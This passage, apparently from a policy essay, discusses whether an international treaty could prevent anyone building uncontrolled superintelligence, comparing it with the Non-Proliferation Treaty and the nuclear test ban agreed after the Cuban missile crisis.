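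A treaty on superintelligence would also have to meet a much higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Four countries outside that treaty have nuclear weapons, which is disappointing, but the world has survived it. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build an uncontrolled superintelligence even once, and no arms-control treaty with many members has been that reliable. They also concede that the agreement they propose might fail. Even a flawed treaty could give researchers more years to work on safety, which is a good reason to want one, provided that governments don't take it as proof that the danger is over.

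Neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty today, and Brookings advises against treating even their current dialogue as a negotiation over limits. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly after an alarming crisis or a near miss. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. They left out underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect from a distance. After an AI crisis, governments would probably also ban only what they already knew how to check.
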